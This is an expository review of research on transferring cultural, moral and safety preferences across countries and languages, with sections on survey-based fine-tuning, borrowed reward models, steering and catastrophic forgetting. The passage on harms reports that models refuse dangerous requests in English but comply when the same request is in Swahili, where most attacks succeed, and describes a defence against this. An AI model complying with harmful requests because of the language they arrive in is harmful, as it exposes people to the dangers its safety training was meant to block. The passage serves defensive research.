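American examples improved Qwen's answers to questions about Arab customs about as much as Arab examples did. Almheiri and colleagues take this as a sign that cultural common sense transfers well beyond the region. But any 12 examples may simply teach a model how to answer this type of question. Gemma, which gained the most, started at 34.6%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing among three endings. The team also tested how easily a simple classifier could identify each country from Qwen's internal activity. After training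 on Emirati examples, only the UAE became easier to identify, yet accuracy rose for every country.

A cultural effect is more plausible in the completion task. With examples in the prompt, Arab sources averaged one to two points higher than outside sources in both models. But with DITTO, ALLaM did better on the outside examples.

Most of this positive transfer therefore looks like skill at taking the test, and the rest is knowledge. A model can learn what Emiratis serve at a wedding without forgetting what Syrians serve, because both facts can be true. But when raters from two countries prefer opposite replies to the daughter who asks about the family shop, no single reply can satisfy both groups. Gains on the test questions are therefore little evidence of whether advice that Syrians prefer would suit Emiratis.

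### One model for each country

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained models on values from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart. They kept the questions about how people ought to live and took the answers of 100 people in each of 20 countries, sampled to match the population by sex, age and education. Language models turned these answers into about 500,000 preference pairs. For example, a respondent's views on family and work might become a user's dilemma about the two, with a preferred reply that takes the respondent's side and a rejected reply that takes the other. The pairs are synthetic, but the two replies differ more widely in values than those in standard preference data.

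The team used DPO to train separate Llama-3.1-8B models for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, with about 18,000 preference pairs each. They tested the models against a different survey, GLOBE, which used responses from about 17,300 middle managers to score societies on nine dimensions, such as deference to power and planning for the future. Each model answered 900 dilemmas, and GPT-5 Mini rated every answer on a seven-point scale. The error is the difference between the model's mean score and the country's score on each dimension, averaged across dimensions.

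Training reduced the error for every country, by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Telling the untrained model where the user was from reduced it by only 1.4% to 6.3%, which wasn't statistically significant. Putting the country's GLOBE scores in the prompt often didn't help, even though the test measured those same scores. Training on Community Alignment's human comparisons helped moderately for India but not for Brazil, even though it used more pairs. In a separate check for India, pairs based on invented personas reduced the error by 7.0%, while the same number of pairs based on survey answers reduced it by 18.1%, so the survey evidently added something beyond what the models writing the pairs could supply about India on their own.

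People in three of the countries compared responses from the trained and untrained models, without knowing which was which, and picked the one they thought more typical of their country's values. They picked the trained model's response 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the result in Brazil wasn't clearly above chance. The team had selected the dilemmas on which the two models' automatic scores differed most, so people would probably notice less difference on ordinary prompts.

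These results compare each model only with the country it learned from, so they fill only the diagonal of a transfer matrix. Agarwal and colleagues also compared the models with each other, which gives a clue about the other cells. The models retained only about 18% of the variation between the countries' profiles, or 30% with SFT instead of DPO, so much of what they learned was probably common to all five.

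An invented example shows how a shift shared by all the models can look like alignment with each country. Suppose the untrained model scores 3.0 on some dimension, while India scores 5.5 and Japan 4.5. Training moves the Indian model to 4.1 and the Japanese model to 3.9. The error for India falls from 2.5 to 1.4 with the Indian model, but it would fall to 1.6 with the Japanese one, so Japanese data would have given India most of the same benefit. If the real models behave like this, training on one of these countries would help the others on average, but each country would still lose much of what sets it apart. Confirming this would require each model's error against every other country's profile.

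Training worsened the match on humane orientation and hardly changed it on gender egalitarianism. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that matching some countries on gender would require the model to endorse unequal rights to work, which its earlier safety training discourages. If so, the developers' norms persisted despite training on 18,000 pairs of another population's preferences. Whether that is a failure depends on the earlier argument about third parties, since the women who would lose equal rights to work aren't the ones asking the model.

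*PALMs* (Dey, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained national models on the human choices in Community Alignment. Its overall score, from 0 to 1, combines a model's fit to a country's personality traits, customs, values and morals. For Brazil, SFT and DPO raised the score from 0.47 to 0.59. Adding machine-written explanations of each choice, in terms of the rater's likely personality, values and moral intuitions, raised it to 0.62.

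This is a better result for Brazil than Agarwal and colleagues got from the same dataset, but Dey and colleagues gave their models a profile of each person to imitate, with age, gender, education and political leaning, during both training and testing. The models may have learned how to use a profile more than they learned Brazilian values. The main results again compare each model only with people from its own country. CultureLLM, a model that another team had tuned on survey data, scored below the untuned Llama model for all five countries, though the two may differ in more than their survey training.

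### One model for fourteen countries

Tuning a model on survey answers can also erase the differences it is supposed to teach. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train six open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, each on all the countries together. The training data were World Values Survey answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries, and the prompt specified whom to imitate, such as a woman from Nigeria with a given age, education and social class. They then tested the models on 80 other people per country.

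Two scores describe the results, and both rest on one measure of similarity. For a question with k ordered options, the similarity of answers a and b is

1 − |a − b| / (k − 1)

For unordered options, similarity is 1 if the answers are the same and 0 otherwise. *Alignment* is the average similarity between the model's answer and that of the person it is imitating. *Diversity* is the average of 1 minus the similarity between the model's answers for two personas from different countries. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

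Alignment rose in all six models, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, but diversity fell sharply (see the next table). Diversity among the real respondents was 37.9.

| Model | Diversity before tuning | After tuning on 14 countries | After tuning without the US and Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
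| Qwen3-4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

The two changes are compatible. A persona's age, sex and country only partly predict that person's answer, and when they predict it poorly, the safest guess is the most common answer. As in the earlier 60/40 example, always giving the majority's answer matches better than reproducing the split but has zero diversity. After tuning, the models picked the most common human answer 46% to 58% of the time, up from about 40%. They used 1.1 to 1.7 different options per question, while people used 3.6.

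The figure of 37.9 overstates how much countries differ, because it compares individuals, and two people from the same country would often disagree too. A model could lose some of this diversity and still reflect differences between countries. But the tuned models gave almost everyone the same answer, so their answers could differ little between countries.

The single answer that a model converged on wasn't always the most popular one. Asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents said "somewhat", yet nearly all the tuned models answered "not very much" every time. Zhang, Xu and Zhang interpret this as the models falling back on a cautious option close to most people's answers. But that option wouldn't score best on their own measure, because an option that more than half of people choose always has the highest expected similarity. Qwen3, tuned without American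 and Australian answers, settled on a frequency of attending religious services that only 6% of people had chosen.

The run without the US and Australia tested whether diversity fell because those countries' answers outweighed the rest. If so, removing them should have restored some diversity, but diversity rose only slightly in the two Llama models and fell in the other four. Fine-tuning on answers from the remaining twelve countries, including New Zealand, was enough to make the models' answers less diverse. This run changed only the fine-tuning data, so Western influence from pretraining may still affect which answer a model converges on.

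Zhang, Xu and Zhang propose that the cause is a bias towards low rank. Rank is, loosely, the number of independent directions in which a network's internal activity varies, and trained networks tend to use few of them. According to this hypothesis, pretraining has already used most of the available directions, and fine-tuning is limited to the rest. Fine-tuning would then keep the strongest pattern in the data, such as what most people answer, and lose weaker ones, such as how Tajiks differ from Bolivians.

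To test this, the team listed the 100 most active neurons in each layer for every question. In most runs, fewer than 10% of the neurons on the list before tuning were still on it afterwards. For most models, the number of neurons added to the list was less than half the number originally on it.

The team says this isn't causal proof. The number of active neurons is also an indirect measure of rank, because a thousand neurons that rise and fall together vary in only one direction. The safest-guess explanation might explain the results without any limit on rank. Looking at the models' full probabilities could help separate the two explanations. If the models have lost the distinctions between countries, a Nigerian and an Australian persona should produce nearly the same probabilities for every option. If the models still distinguish the countries but give only the most likely answer, the probabilities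 should differ even where the answer is the same.

Competition between countries' data inside one model can't be the whole cause either. In PLURAL, each country had its own model, and the models still ended up much alike.

Alignment rose on average, so the typical respondent got a closer match after tuning, and flattening alone doesn't show that any country was worse off. The clearest loss was for one Nigerian persona, whose match fell in every model family, most sharply in the Qwen models, from 51.5 to 37.6. This loss is interference, and it is also displacement wherever the new answer is the majority's. Zhang, Xu and Zhang present the case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such losses are. The loss occurred even though the training data included as many Nigerians as Americans.

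## Carrying preferences from one language to another

The language of a question can give a model a clue to which group is asking, which it often lacks when two groups write in the same language. In principle, a model could learn one set of norms for English prompts and another for Greek ones, so that training on English speakers' judgements would not change its answers in Greek. How far this happens depends on how much of the model's internal processing the two languages share.

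### Why languages help and hinder each other

A multilingual model uses the same parameters for every language. It splits text into tokens, which are short strings of characters, and turns them into lists of numbers that its layers transform in sequence. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) reviews evidence that the middle layers represent a sentence and its translation similarly, in a shared space biased towards English. Later layers turn the result back into the user's language. A model that has read in English what share of the human body is water can therefore often give the figure when asked in Korean.

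Sharing also has drawbacks. All the languages have to share a model's limited number of parameters, and researchers call the resulting loss in performance the curse of multilinguality. The training data also contains far more text in English than in other languages, which is why the shared space leans towards English.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured the help and the competition in 774 training runs. They trained a model on equal parts of a source language and a target language, and counted how much text it needed to predict the target language as well as a model trained on 42 billion tokens of that language alone. The transfer score is

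2 − (tokens the bilingual model needed) / (tokens the one-language model needed)

If the source language doesn't help, the bilingual model needs twice as many tokens, because half of them are in the source language, and the score is 0. A model that needed 63 billion tokens would score +0.5, while one that needed 100 billion would score about −0.4, which indicates interference.

Longpre and colleagues measured transfer directly for 80 pairs of languages and estimated the rest of a 38-by-38 matrix from other training signals. Transfer scores averaged −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. The scores are normalised, so the gap between the averages is easier to interpret than their size. A shared script mattered more than a shared language family, probably because languages with the same alphabet have many tokens in common. English was among the five most helpful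 sources for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison, and French for 16. But help often went only one way. Across all pairs, the correlation between A's effect on B and B's effect on A was −0.11, which is close to zero. French and Spanish, for example, help each other about equally, but Chinese and Farsi don't.

To measure the competition for capacity, the team varied the number of languages, K, along with the number of parameters, N, and the amount of text in each language, D. Their fitted formula for a model's prediction error is

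L = L₀ + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^(−0.04) / D^β

where the other letters are constants. The exponent 0.11 means that every added language takes up some capacity. The exponent −0.04 means that each language needs slightly less text of its own, because the others help. To serve four times as many languages equally well, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less per language. That's a mild curse, but the calculation assumes equal amounts of text in every language. Hindi and Swahili have so little that the models in the study had to read the same text many times over, and they learned less from each repetition.

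All these figures concern predicting the next word, and moral judgements may transfer differently. *MET* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on moral reasoning in one language at a time and tested it in six. Training in Korean or Hindi, which both put the verb at the end of the sentence, raised the score in the other by 2.1 points. Chinese and Korean speakers share a Confucian heritage, but training in Chinese raised the Korean score by only 0.8 points, and training in Korean lowered the Chinese score by 0.4. The differences are small, but they suggest that transfer depends more on grammar than on culture. In English and Chinese, training in the language itself lowered the score, while training in some other language raised it.

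### Borrowed reward models

Collecting human comparisons is expensive, and most public ones are in English. In 2024, two teams tested whether developers could do without comparisons in the user's language.

In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on human ratings in one language and used it to improve a model that writes in another. They had ratings in six languages for summaries and in three for open-ended dialogue. They used the reward model's scores either for reinforcement learning or to pick the best of several sampled answers. In the best cases, people preferred the improved model's responses to the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model's more than 70% of the time. Over the 30 pairings of different languages for summaries, picking the best of several answers won 58.8% of comparisons, as judged by PaLM-2-L, a large model. Translating the ratings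 first and training a new reward model on them gave 57.5%.

More surprisingly, a foreign reward model sometimes worked better than a native one. Wu and colleagues suspect that a reward model learns to give higher scores to particular words in its training language. A model that writes in the same language can learn to use those words, but one that writes in another language rarely can. Their evidence for this is thin, since a formula based only on which words a summary contained explained 65% of the variation in a reward model's scores in its own language, only slightly more than the 63% it explained in other languages.

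Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, went further and called English a lingua franca for reward models. They trained some reward models on 86,000 English preference pairs and others on translations of the same pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean or Chinese. In tests in those four languages, the models trained on English beat those trained on the test language by 3 to 4% on average. The table shows this advantage, in percentage points of accuracy, for reward models built on the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2.

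| Test language | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +7.2 | +2.0 | +1.3 | +6.9 | +4.3 |
| Italian | +7.6 | +6.8 | +0.2 | +9.4 | +6.0 |
| Korean | +0.2 | +0.6 | +3.4 | +12.9 | +4.3 |
| Chinese | −14.0 | +4.1 | +1.4 | +26.7 | +4.6 |

Much of the English reward models' advantage comes from the reasoning tasks, which are mathematics and programming, and whether a Python function works doesn't depend on anyone's norms. Without those tasks, the average advantage across all four languages and both models that Hong and colleagues tested falls from 4.0 points to 1.5, and in Chinese the English reward models do worse than the native ones.

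Hong and colleagues' experiment can't show whether Koreans and Americans want the same things from a model, because it contains no Korean preferences. The "Korean" reward model learned from a machine translation of the English pairs, and the Korean test was a machine translation of an English test. The experiment compares learning one set of preferences directly with learning it from a translation, and it isn't surprising that learning directly worked better. Hong and colleagues also found that training on Korean made the model's internal representations of five languages more alike than training on English did, and they think this loss of detail hurt the model's judgement.

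Wu and colleagues' ratings did come from speakers of each language, so their results are better evidence about people's preferences. But the results mostly concern summaries, and a summary that leaves out the main point is bad in any language. In the dialogue task, some of what carried over was a crude preference based on length. The reward models' choices matched a simple length rule on 72.6% of pairs, when their accuracy alone would predict about 57%, and the rule was sometimes more accurate than the models. Wu and colleagues say that their assumption that quality is the same in every language fails for culture-specific questions, where they expect less transfer.

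### Good answers and locally good answers

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a later benchmark that tests reward models on such questions. It covers ten cultures, each in its own language. Each item has a prompt, one correct response and three wrong ones. A model wrote the correct response using the relevant cultural information, and models given mismatched information wrote the wrong ones. Random guessing would score 25%, and the best reward model averaged 76.5%.

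The team then trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against 17 reward models and tested the results on cultural questions in many languages. A reward model's score on a translated general-purpose benchmark, like the one Hong and colleagues used, explained less than 10% of the variation in the trained models' scores, while its CARB score explained more than 60%. So a developer who picks a reward model for recognising good answers in many languages learns little about whether it will reward locally appropriate ones. *CRISP* (2026), which trains a reward model on cultural propriety, cites several other studies with similar findings.

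The leading reward models did well on safety in every culture. They did worst on questions of values, taken from the World Values Survey, and their accuracy on these varied most from one culture to another. This is roughly what one would expect if cultures share standards of quality and safety but not values. However, many reward models responded to surface features, such as an explicit mention of the culture, so part of a good score may come from rewarding answers that name the right country.

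*CARE*, by Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025), tested native preferences instead of borrowed ones and found that they helped. Native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese rated nine models' answers to 3,490 questions, most of them about their own cultures, and the team used DPO to train several models on the best and worst answer to each question. On a ten-point scale, the average score of Gemma-2-9B rose from 6.49 to 6.89 on Chinese questions, from 5.33 to 5.84 on Arab ones and from 5.09 to 5.28 on Japanese ones. General-purpose preference data, most of it translated from English, helped less, even with up to 17 times as much of it. Mistral-7B, which started with little knowledge of these cultures, hardly improved.

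*CARE* also found that adding questions about foreign cultures to the training data raised scores on the local culture, from 4.69 to 4.87 in Chinese and from 2.98 to 3.50 in Arabic. As with the Arab customs in the previous section, training on foreign cultures needn't displace the local one.

Only nine people (two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese) supplied the main ratings. When Guo and colleagues had other native speakers rate a sample again, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.84 and 0.92, about twice as high as for the toxicity ratings in Ali and colleagues' experiment. Such close agreement suggests that locals know the answer to most of these questions. The daughter's question about the family shop has no such answer, and nine raters would be far too few to settle it.

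### Harms that everyone recognises, and harms that locals recognise

Developers most want safety standards to carry over from one language to another. Yet models often refuse a dangerous request in English and comply with the same request in Swahili. In *MPO*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) tied this to the reward gap, which they define as the average log-probability per token of a safe answer minus that of an unsafe one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 1.58 in English, where 9% of attacks succeeded, and 0.05 in Swahili, where 57% succeeded.

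Their training method pushes the gap in each of the other languages towards the English gap. An added penalty keeps the model's internal representations of English prompts where they were, so English influences the other languages but not the reverse. The team used just 100 English safety pairs and their translations. The average success rate of one set of attacks fell from 32% to 6%, and the rate in Swahili fell from 38% to 11%. General ability in the other languages barely changed.

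This deliberately transfers A's standard to B. The earlier argument about third parties supports doing so, because the victim of a crime is no better off when the criminal uses a different language. But the method can only carry over what is in the English safety data, which won't include a slur that is unknown outside one country.

In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on one kind of harm protects against another. They paid native speakers of eight languages to write prompts that might draw a harmful answer, roughly 900 per language, and to mark each harm as global or local. People anywhere would recognise a global harm, such as a Spanish prompt that asks how many detergent capsules would be lethal. Recognising a local harm takes knowledge of a culture or its history. For example, one Filipino prompt asks why the Badjao shouldn't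 be educated. To see the harm, a reader needs to know that the Badjao are an indigenous people whom the Philippine school system has neglected. About a third of the 7,419 prompts involved local harms.

Native speakers had no further part in making the training data. The team took 100 of the prompts in each language, half global and half local, and had a language model write variations on them. Two models answered each variation, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. The training data thus relied on native speakers to decide what counted as a harm and on GPT-4 to judge the responses.

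Aakanksha and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Aya 23, in six of the languages. They compared three mixtures: safety pairs only, no safety pairs, and 15% safety pairs with 85% general-purpose ones. The third is closest to what developers do. They also used the 15% mixture to train separate models on global harms only and on local harms only. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers after SFT and DPO, with the reduction from the starting model in brackets.

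| Safety examples in training | Answers to local prompts | Answers to global prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Global harms only | 10.7% (−59.3%) | 12.2% (−66.2%) |
| Local harms only | 7.6% (−71.1%) | 8.0% (−77.8%) |
| Both | 10.6% (−59.7%) | 12.9% (−64.3%) |

Training on examples of local harms reduced harmful answers to global prompts by more than training on global examples did. Working out what is wrong with a question about the Badjao may teach a model something more general about contempt than another question about poison would. But then it's odd that training on both kinds worked less well than training on local examples alone, for local and global prompts alike. With SFT alone, the advantage of local examples on global prompts was also much smaller (11.0% harmful answers against 12.7%). The ranking of the three training sets therefore doesn't look solid, but the transfer in both directions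 does, since every version of the training cut both kinds of harm by more than half.

GPT-4 both set the standard for training and judged the results. Native speakers who checked a sample judged 56.7% of the starting model's answers harmful, compared with GPT-4's 30.8%, and 30.5% of the trained model's answers, compared with GPT-4's 14.4%. By the human count, training reduced harmful answers by 46% instead of 53%. So the improvement is real, but GPT-4 misses about half of what speakers of these languages object to, and Aakanksha and colleagues suspect that it is least reliable on local harms. In French, local harms increased after training even though harmful answers fell by 32% overall, and the team has no explanation for this.

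*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* reports gains in every language and no trade-off between them. This can seem reassuring, but the experiment couldn't have detected displacement, because it had no prompts to which French speakers would want one answer and Hindi speakers the opposite. Its global and local prompts both call for much the same response, which is to refuse or object. In the invented transfer matrix, these prompts correspond to pairs on which A and B agree.

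### The emergency number

Han and colleagues included questions whose answer should change with the language, such as "What is the emergency number?" The answer is 911 in the United States and 112 in Greece. A model that has learned to treat a question and its translation as the same question may answer 911 when asked in Greek.

The researchers tested a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model before and after applying methods that bring languages closer together, and measured two changes in accuracy. *Transfer* is the change on universal questions, which come from exams in academic and professional subjects. *Localisation* is the change on questions about everyday life in particular countries, such as food and holidays. The researchers removed the country's name from these questions so that the model had to infer it from the language. They ran both tests in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese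 and Arabic.

| | Universal questions | Local questions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.9% | 47.6% |
| Internal activity pushed towards English | 59.1% | 47.0% |
| SFT on translated instructions | 59.7% | 46.9% |
| Cross-lingual optimisation | 60.8% | 44.3% |

Cross-lingual optimisation is a variant of DPO that trains on questions and answers in several languages. For a question in Greek, it labels the Greek answer "chosen" and the English version of the same answer "rejected", and for a question in English it does the reverse. It raised scores by 1.9 points on universal questions and lowered them by 3.4 on local ones. A fourth method, which directly rewards the model for representing translations alike, raised scores by 2.3 points on universal questions and also lowered them on local ones.

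The training data were 6,000 English questions and answers, translated into the other six languages. They weren't designed to teach American customs, but every language received the same answers, so the data contained no example of an answer that should change with the language. Han and colleagues trained models with the two strongest methods at ten times the learning rate they used for plain SFT, which may partly explain both the larger gains and the larger losses from those methods.

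By these figures, cross-lingual optimisation improves accuracy on average only if more than about 64% of a user's questions are universal. The loss on local questions also varied widely between languages. Accuracy fell from 38.9% to 31.7% in Arabic but only from 58.6% to 57.9% in Chinese.

Spanish and Arabic are each spoken in many countries, but the test counts only Spain's answers as correct in Spanish and only Algeria's in Arabic. A model that switched to Mexican or Egyptian answers would therefore lose points while serving many users better. Han and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation for lost points. About 40% of the local questions included an American or British answer among the options, and as training went on, the models chose that answer more often in the other languages. This is displacement, though of facts and customs rather than moral views.

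#### Where local answers sit in the model

Han and colleagues next tested whether the model had lost its local knowledge or had only stopped using it. They used steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it answers but leaves its parameters alone. They ran the model on questions with and without the country's name and averaged the difference in activity at a given layer. When the model then answered questions that didn't name a country, they added twice that average difference to the layer's activity, which in effect signals that the question is about a particular place without naming it. They made an English version the same way, from the difference between English questions and their translations.

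Steering towards English helped universal questions most at layer 20 of the model's 48 layers, while steering towards the local context helped local questions most at layer 28. At layer 28 the two steering directions are almost at right angles, so steering along one hardly affects the other. They overlap more at layer 20, where local steering raised accuracy on local questions by only about a point. These results fit the model's internal activity, which became similar across languages in the middle layers for universal questions but stayed distinct until later layers for local ones.

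The next table gives accuracy on local questions with and without local steering at layer 28.

| | Without steering | With steering | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.6% | 55.3% | 7.6 points |
| After SFT on translated instructions | 46.9% | 54.5% | 7.6 points |
| After cross-lingual optimisation | 44.3% | 51.9% | 7.6 points |

With steering, the model trained by cross-lingual optimisation does better on local questions than the starting model did without it. Han and colleagues conclude that training suppresses cultural knowledge more than it erases it, though they add that some is lost for good. The last column suggests a more pessimistic reading, because steering helped all three models equally, including the starting model. It brought out local knowledge that even the starting model wasn't using, but it didn't close the 3.4-point gap that cross-lingual optimisation had created.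 In Arabic, the trained model reached only 36.9% with steering, which is below the starting model's score without it.

Steering the starting model at both layers, which needs no retraining, may be the most useful option for developers. It raised accuracy from 58.9% to 59.4% on universal questions and from 47.6% to 55.4% on local ones. Cross-lingual optimisation still gives more universal knowledge, but with much greater drawbacks. The steered model kept some English bias, choosing the American or British option 30% of the time when there was one.

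#### Consistent answers and local ones

Some researchers don't want models to give different answers in different languages. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) asks a model the same culturally sensitive question in many languages and finds the answer it gives in the most languages. It then uses DPO to train the model towards that answer in all of them. In languages where the model answered differently, its original answer becomes the rejected one.

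Whether this training corrects an error or removes a legitimate difference depends on the question. A model that can answer "What number do people in Greece call in an emergency?" correctly in Greek should give the same answer in Korean. But "What number should I call?" has many correct answers, and the same training would replace them with the most common one. The risk is greater for questions like the one about the family shop, where the model's most common answer across languages may be little more than a translation of its English answer.

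Knowing a country's customs is also different from sharing its values, and switching languages seems to change a model's values only a little. *GYROval* (2026) asked eleven models the same questions about values in different languages. Their scores shifted by more than chance would explain, but their ranking relative to one another mostly held. On a scale where 1 is perfect stability, the ranking's stability was 0.90 for personal emancipation and 0.79 for sacred versus secular values. The paper concludes that a model's underlying values stay largely the same. The stable ranking is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because the ranking would also stay the same if every model became more traditional by the same amount. But if the conclusion is right, a user who writes in her own language mostly gets the values the model already had.

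### Dialects, neglected languages and opinions about countries

A Nigerian who writes to a model in English reveals less about their background than a Greek who writes in Greek. Ryan and colleagues measured how much each stage of post-training helps such users.

The dialect test used transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word and the other guesses it. The players were American, Indian or Nigerian, and the model had to name the word. Before any post-training, Mistral-7B was right about 8% of the time in all three dialects. One version of SFT added 29.3 percentage points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerians and 15.2 for Indians. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about one point to as much as 17.1. Accuracy rose for all three dialects, so this is positive transfer, but it left Indian and Nigerian speakers further behind Americans. Preference training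 after SFT made much less difference.

Training that was meant to be in English also improved models in other languages, partly because some of the data wasn't in English. About 13% of the SFT data for the model Tülu turned out to be in other languages, mostly because ChatGPT users had shared conversations in them. Tülu improved in most of the nine languages tested. Zephyr, whose SFT data were 99.9% English, got significantly worse in six of the nine at finding answers in a passage. Every model got worse at this task in Bengali, by 0.8% to 12.7%. Ryan and colleagues found 71 Bengali examples among Tülu's 1.3 million and none in Zephyr's data. A small amount of text in a language seems to help a model considerably in that language, though 71 examples were too few.

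Skill in a language and agreement with its speakers can move in opposite directions. Ryan and colleagues compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with the answers of people in seven countries. The original Llama 2 agreed with Nigerians 2.5 points more than with Americans, but the chat version agreed with Americans 3.5 points more than with Nigerians. Between the two versions, the American lead over Jordan grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points and the lead over China grew from 1.4 to 3.1, while the differences from Germany and Australia hardly changed. The other models followed the same pattern. These figures are relative, so agreement with Jordanians may have fallen, or it may have risen more slowly than agreement with Americans, as accuracy did for the dialects.

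In one case, a reward model's strong national bias did not carry over to the chat model trained with it. Ryan and colleagues took 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model used to train Starling, an open chat model, score answers naming each of 181 countries. On average, it ranked nearly every other country below the US. Among the countries in Gallup's polls of Americans, its ranking closely matched the respondents', with a correlation of 0.93 for 2017 and 0.85 for 2023. Yet after training with this reward model, Starling ranked countries much as it had before, in line with other models built on the same base.

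Ryan and colleagues suggest that the training prompts probably never raised such questions, so the reward model's scores for Turkmenistan did not affect training. This limits the harm from a borrowed reward model only while the prompts avoid such subjects. An English reward model may be harmless in Korean when the training prompts are about spreadsheets, but could impose the preferences it learned in English when they are about marriage or the care of elderly parents.

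## Training on one group after another

If a model has already been trained on group A's judgements, training it further on group B's costs less than starting again with both groups, and it doesn't require A's data. How much worse the model then works for A's users depends on what the second round of training changes inside the network.

### Why new training disturbs old behaviour

After each batch of examples, training computes a gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each of the network's weights increased. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. When a batch contains only B's preference pairs, the gradient doesn't take A's into account, so training adjusts weights to fit B's pairs even when one of A's answers depends on those weights.

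Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the result in small networks in 1989, and researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) proposed a remedy, elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the loss for task B:

loss(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ / 2) × Σᵢ Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here L_B is the ordinary loss on B's data, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢ* is its value when training on A ended. The squared difference grows as the weight moves away from that value. Fᵢ, the weight's Fisher information, estimates how strongly the model's predictions on A's data depend on the weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *EWGN* (2025) compares the penalty to springs that are stiffer for the weights that matter more for A. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.5 adds 1.25 to the loss if F is 10 and 0.0125 if F is 0.1, so training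 on B mostly changes the weights that matter little for predictions on A's data.

The method relies on large networks having many settings that solve the same task, so a setting that suits B probably lies near the one that suits A. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication with the same title, tested the method on altered images of handwritten digits. Networks trained with it forgot significantly less than those trained plainly, but learned new tasks slightly less efficiently. When A and B want opposite answers to the same prompt, however, the penalty only determines how far B's data can move the answer away from A's.

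The usual measure of forgetting comes from *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017). Let R(i, j) be a model's accuracy on task j after training stage i, with T stages in all. Backward transfer is

BWT = average over earlier tasks i of [R(T, i) − R(i, i)]

Negative backward transfer means that later training made the model worse at earlier tasks. A common measure of forgetting subtracts the final accuracy on a task from the best accuracy the model had reached on it before the last stage. With two stages, backward transfer and forgetting differ only in sign. If the A-trained model in the invented transfer matrix fell from 83% to 71% on A's pairs after training on B's, backward transfer would be −12 points and forgetting 12 points.

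Image-recognition networks can forget earlier tasks severely when trained on new ones, but they forget less when given the task each image comes from. *A Unified and General Framework for Continual Learning* (2024) reports that plain fine-tuning on a succession of image classes gave a backward transfer of −96 points when the network had to choose among all the classes, and −46 when it was given each image's task. A group label might similarly reduce forgetting in a language model.

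Both measures are averages, so a gain on one item can hide a loss on another. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count items one by one. They define forgetting as the share of items that go from right to wrong, and backward transfer as the share that go from wrong to right. They also subtract the changes that guessing would produce. For a test with k options and accuracies a₁ before and a₂ after training, the expected share of items that go from right to wrong by chance is

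(1 − a₁) / (k − 1) × (1 − a₂)

Preference pairs have only two options, so this correction is large. A model that chose at random on every pair before and after training would seem to forget 25% of them.

### When two gradients conflict

Suppose training takes a small step of size η against B's gradient, g_B. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, use the standard first-order approximation for the effect on an earlier objective:

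change in A's loss ≈ −η × (g_A · g_B)

The dot product g_A · g_B multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. The step for B also lowers A's loss if the dot product is positive, but raises it if the dot product is negative, in which case researchers say the gradients conflict. Dividing the dot product by the gradients' lengths gives their cosine, which runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (right angles) to +1 (the same direction).

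Take a network with two weights, where g_A = (1, 1) and g_B = (1, −3). The dot product is 1 − 3 = −2, and the cosine is −0.45. Gradient projection removes the part of g_B that points against g_A:

g_B − (g_A · g_B / |g_A|²) × g_A = (1, −3) + (2 / 2) × (1, 1) = (2, −2)

The table shows the approximate effects of one step with η = 0.1.

| Direction of the step | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss |
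|---|---|---|
| Against B's gradient, (1, −3) | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| Against the projected gradient, (2, −2) | 0 | −0.8 |

Projection reduces B's progress by a fifth and leaves A's loss unchanged. In general, B keeps a fraction 1 − cosine² of its progress, where the cosine is that of the angle between the two gradients. B therefore keeps most of its progress when the gradients are close to perpendicular and none when they are exactly opposed.

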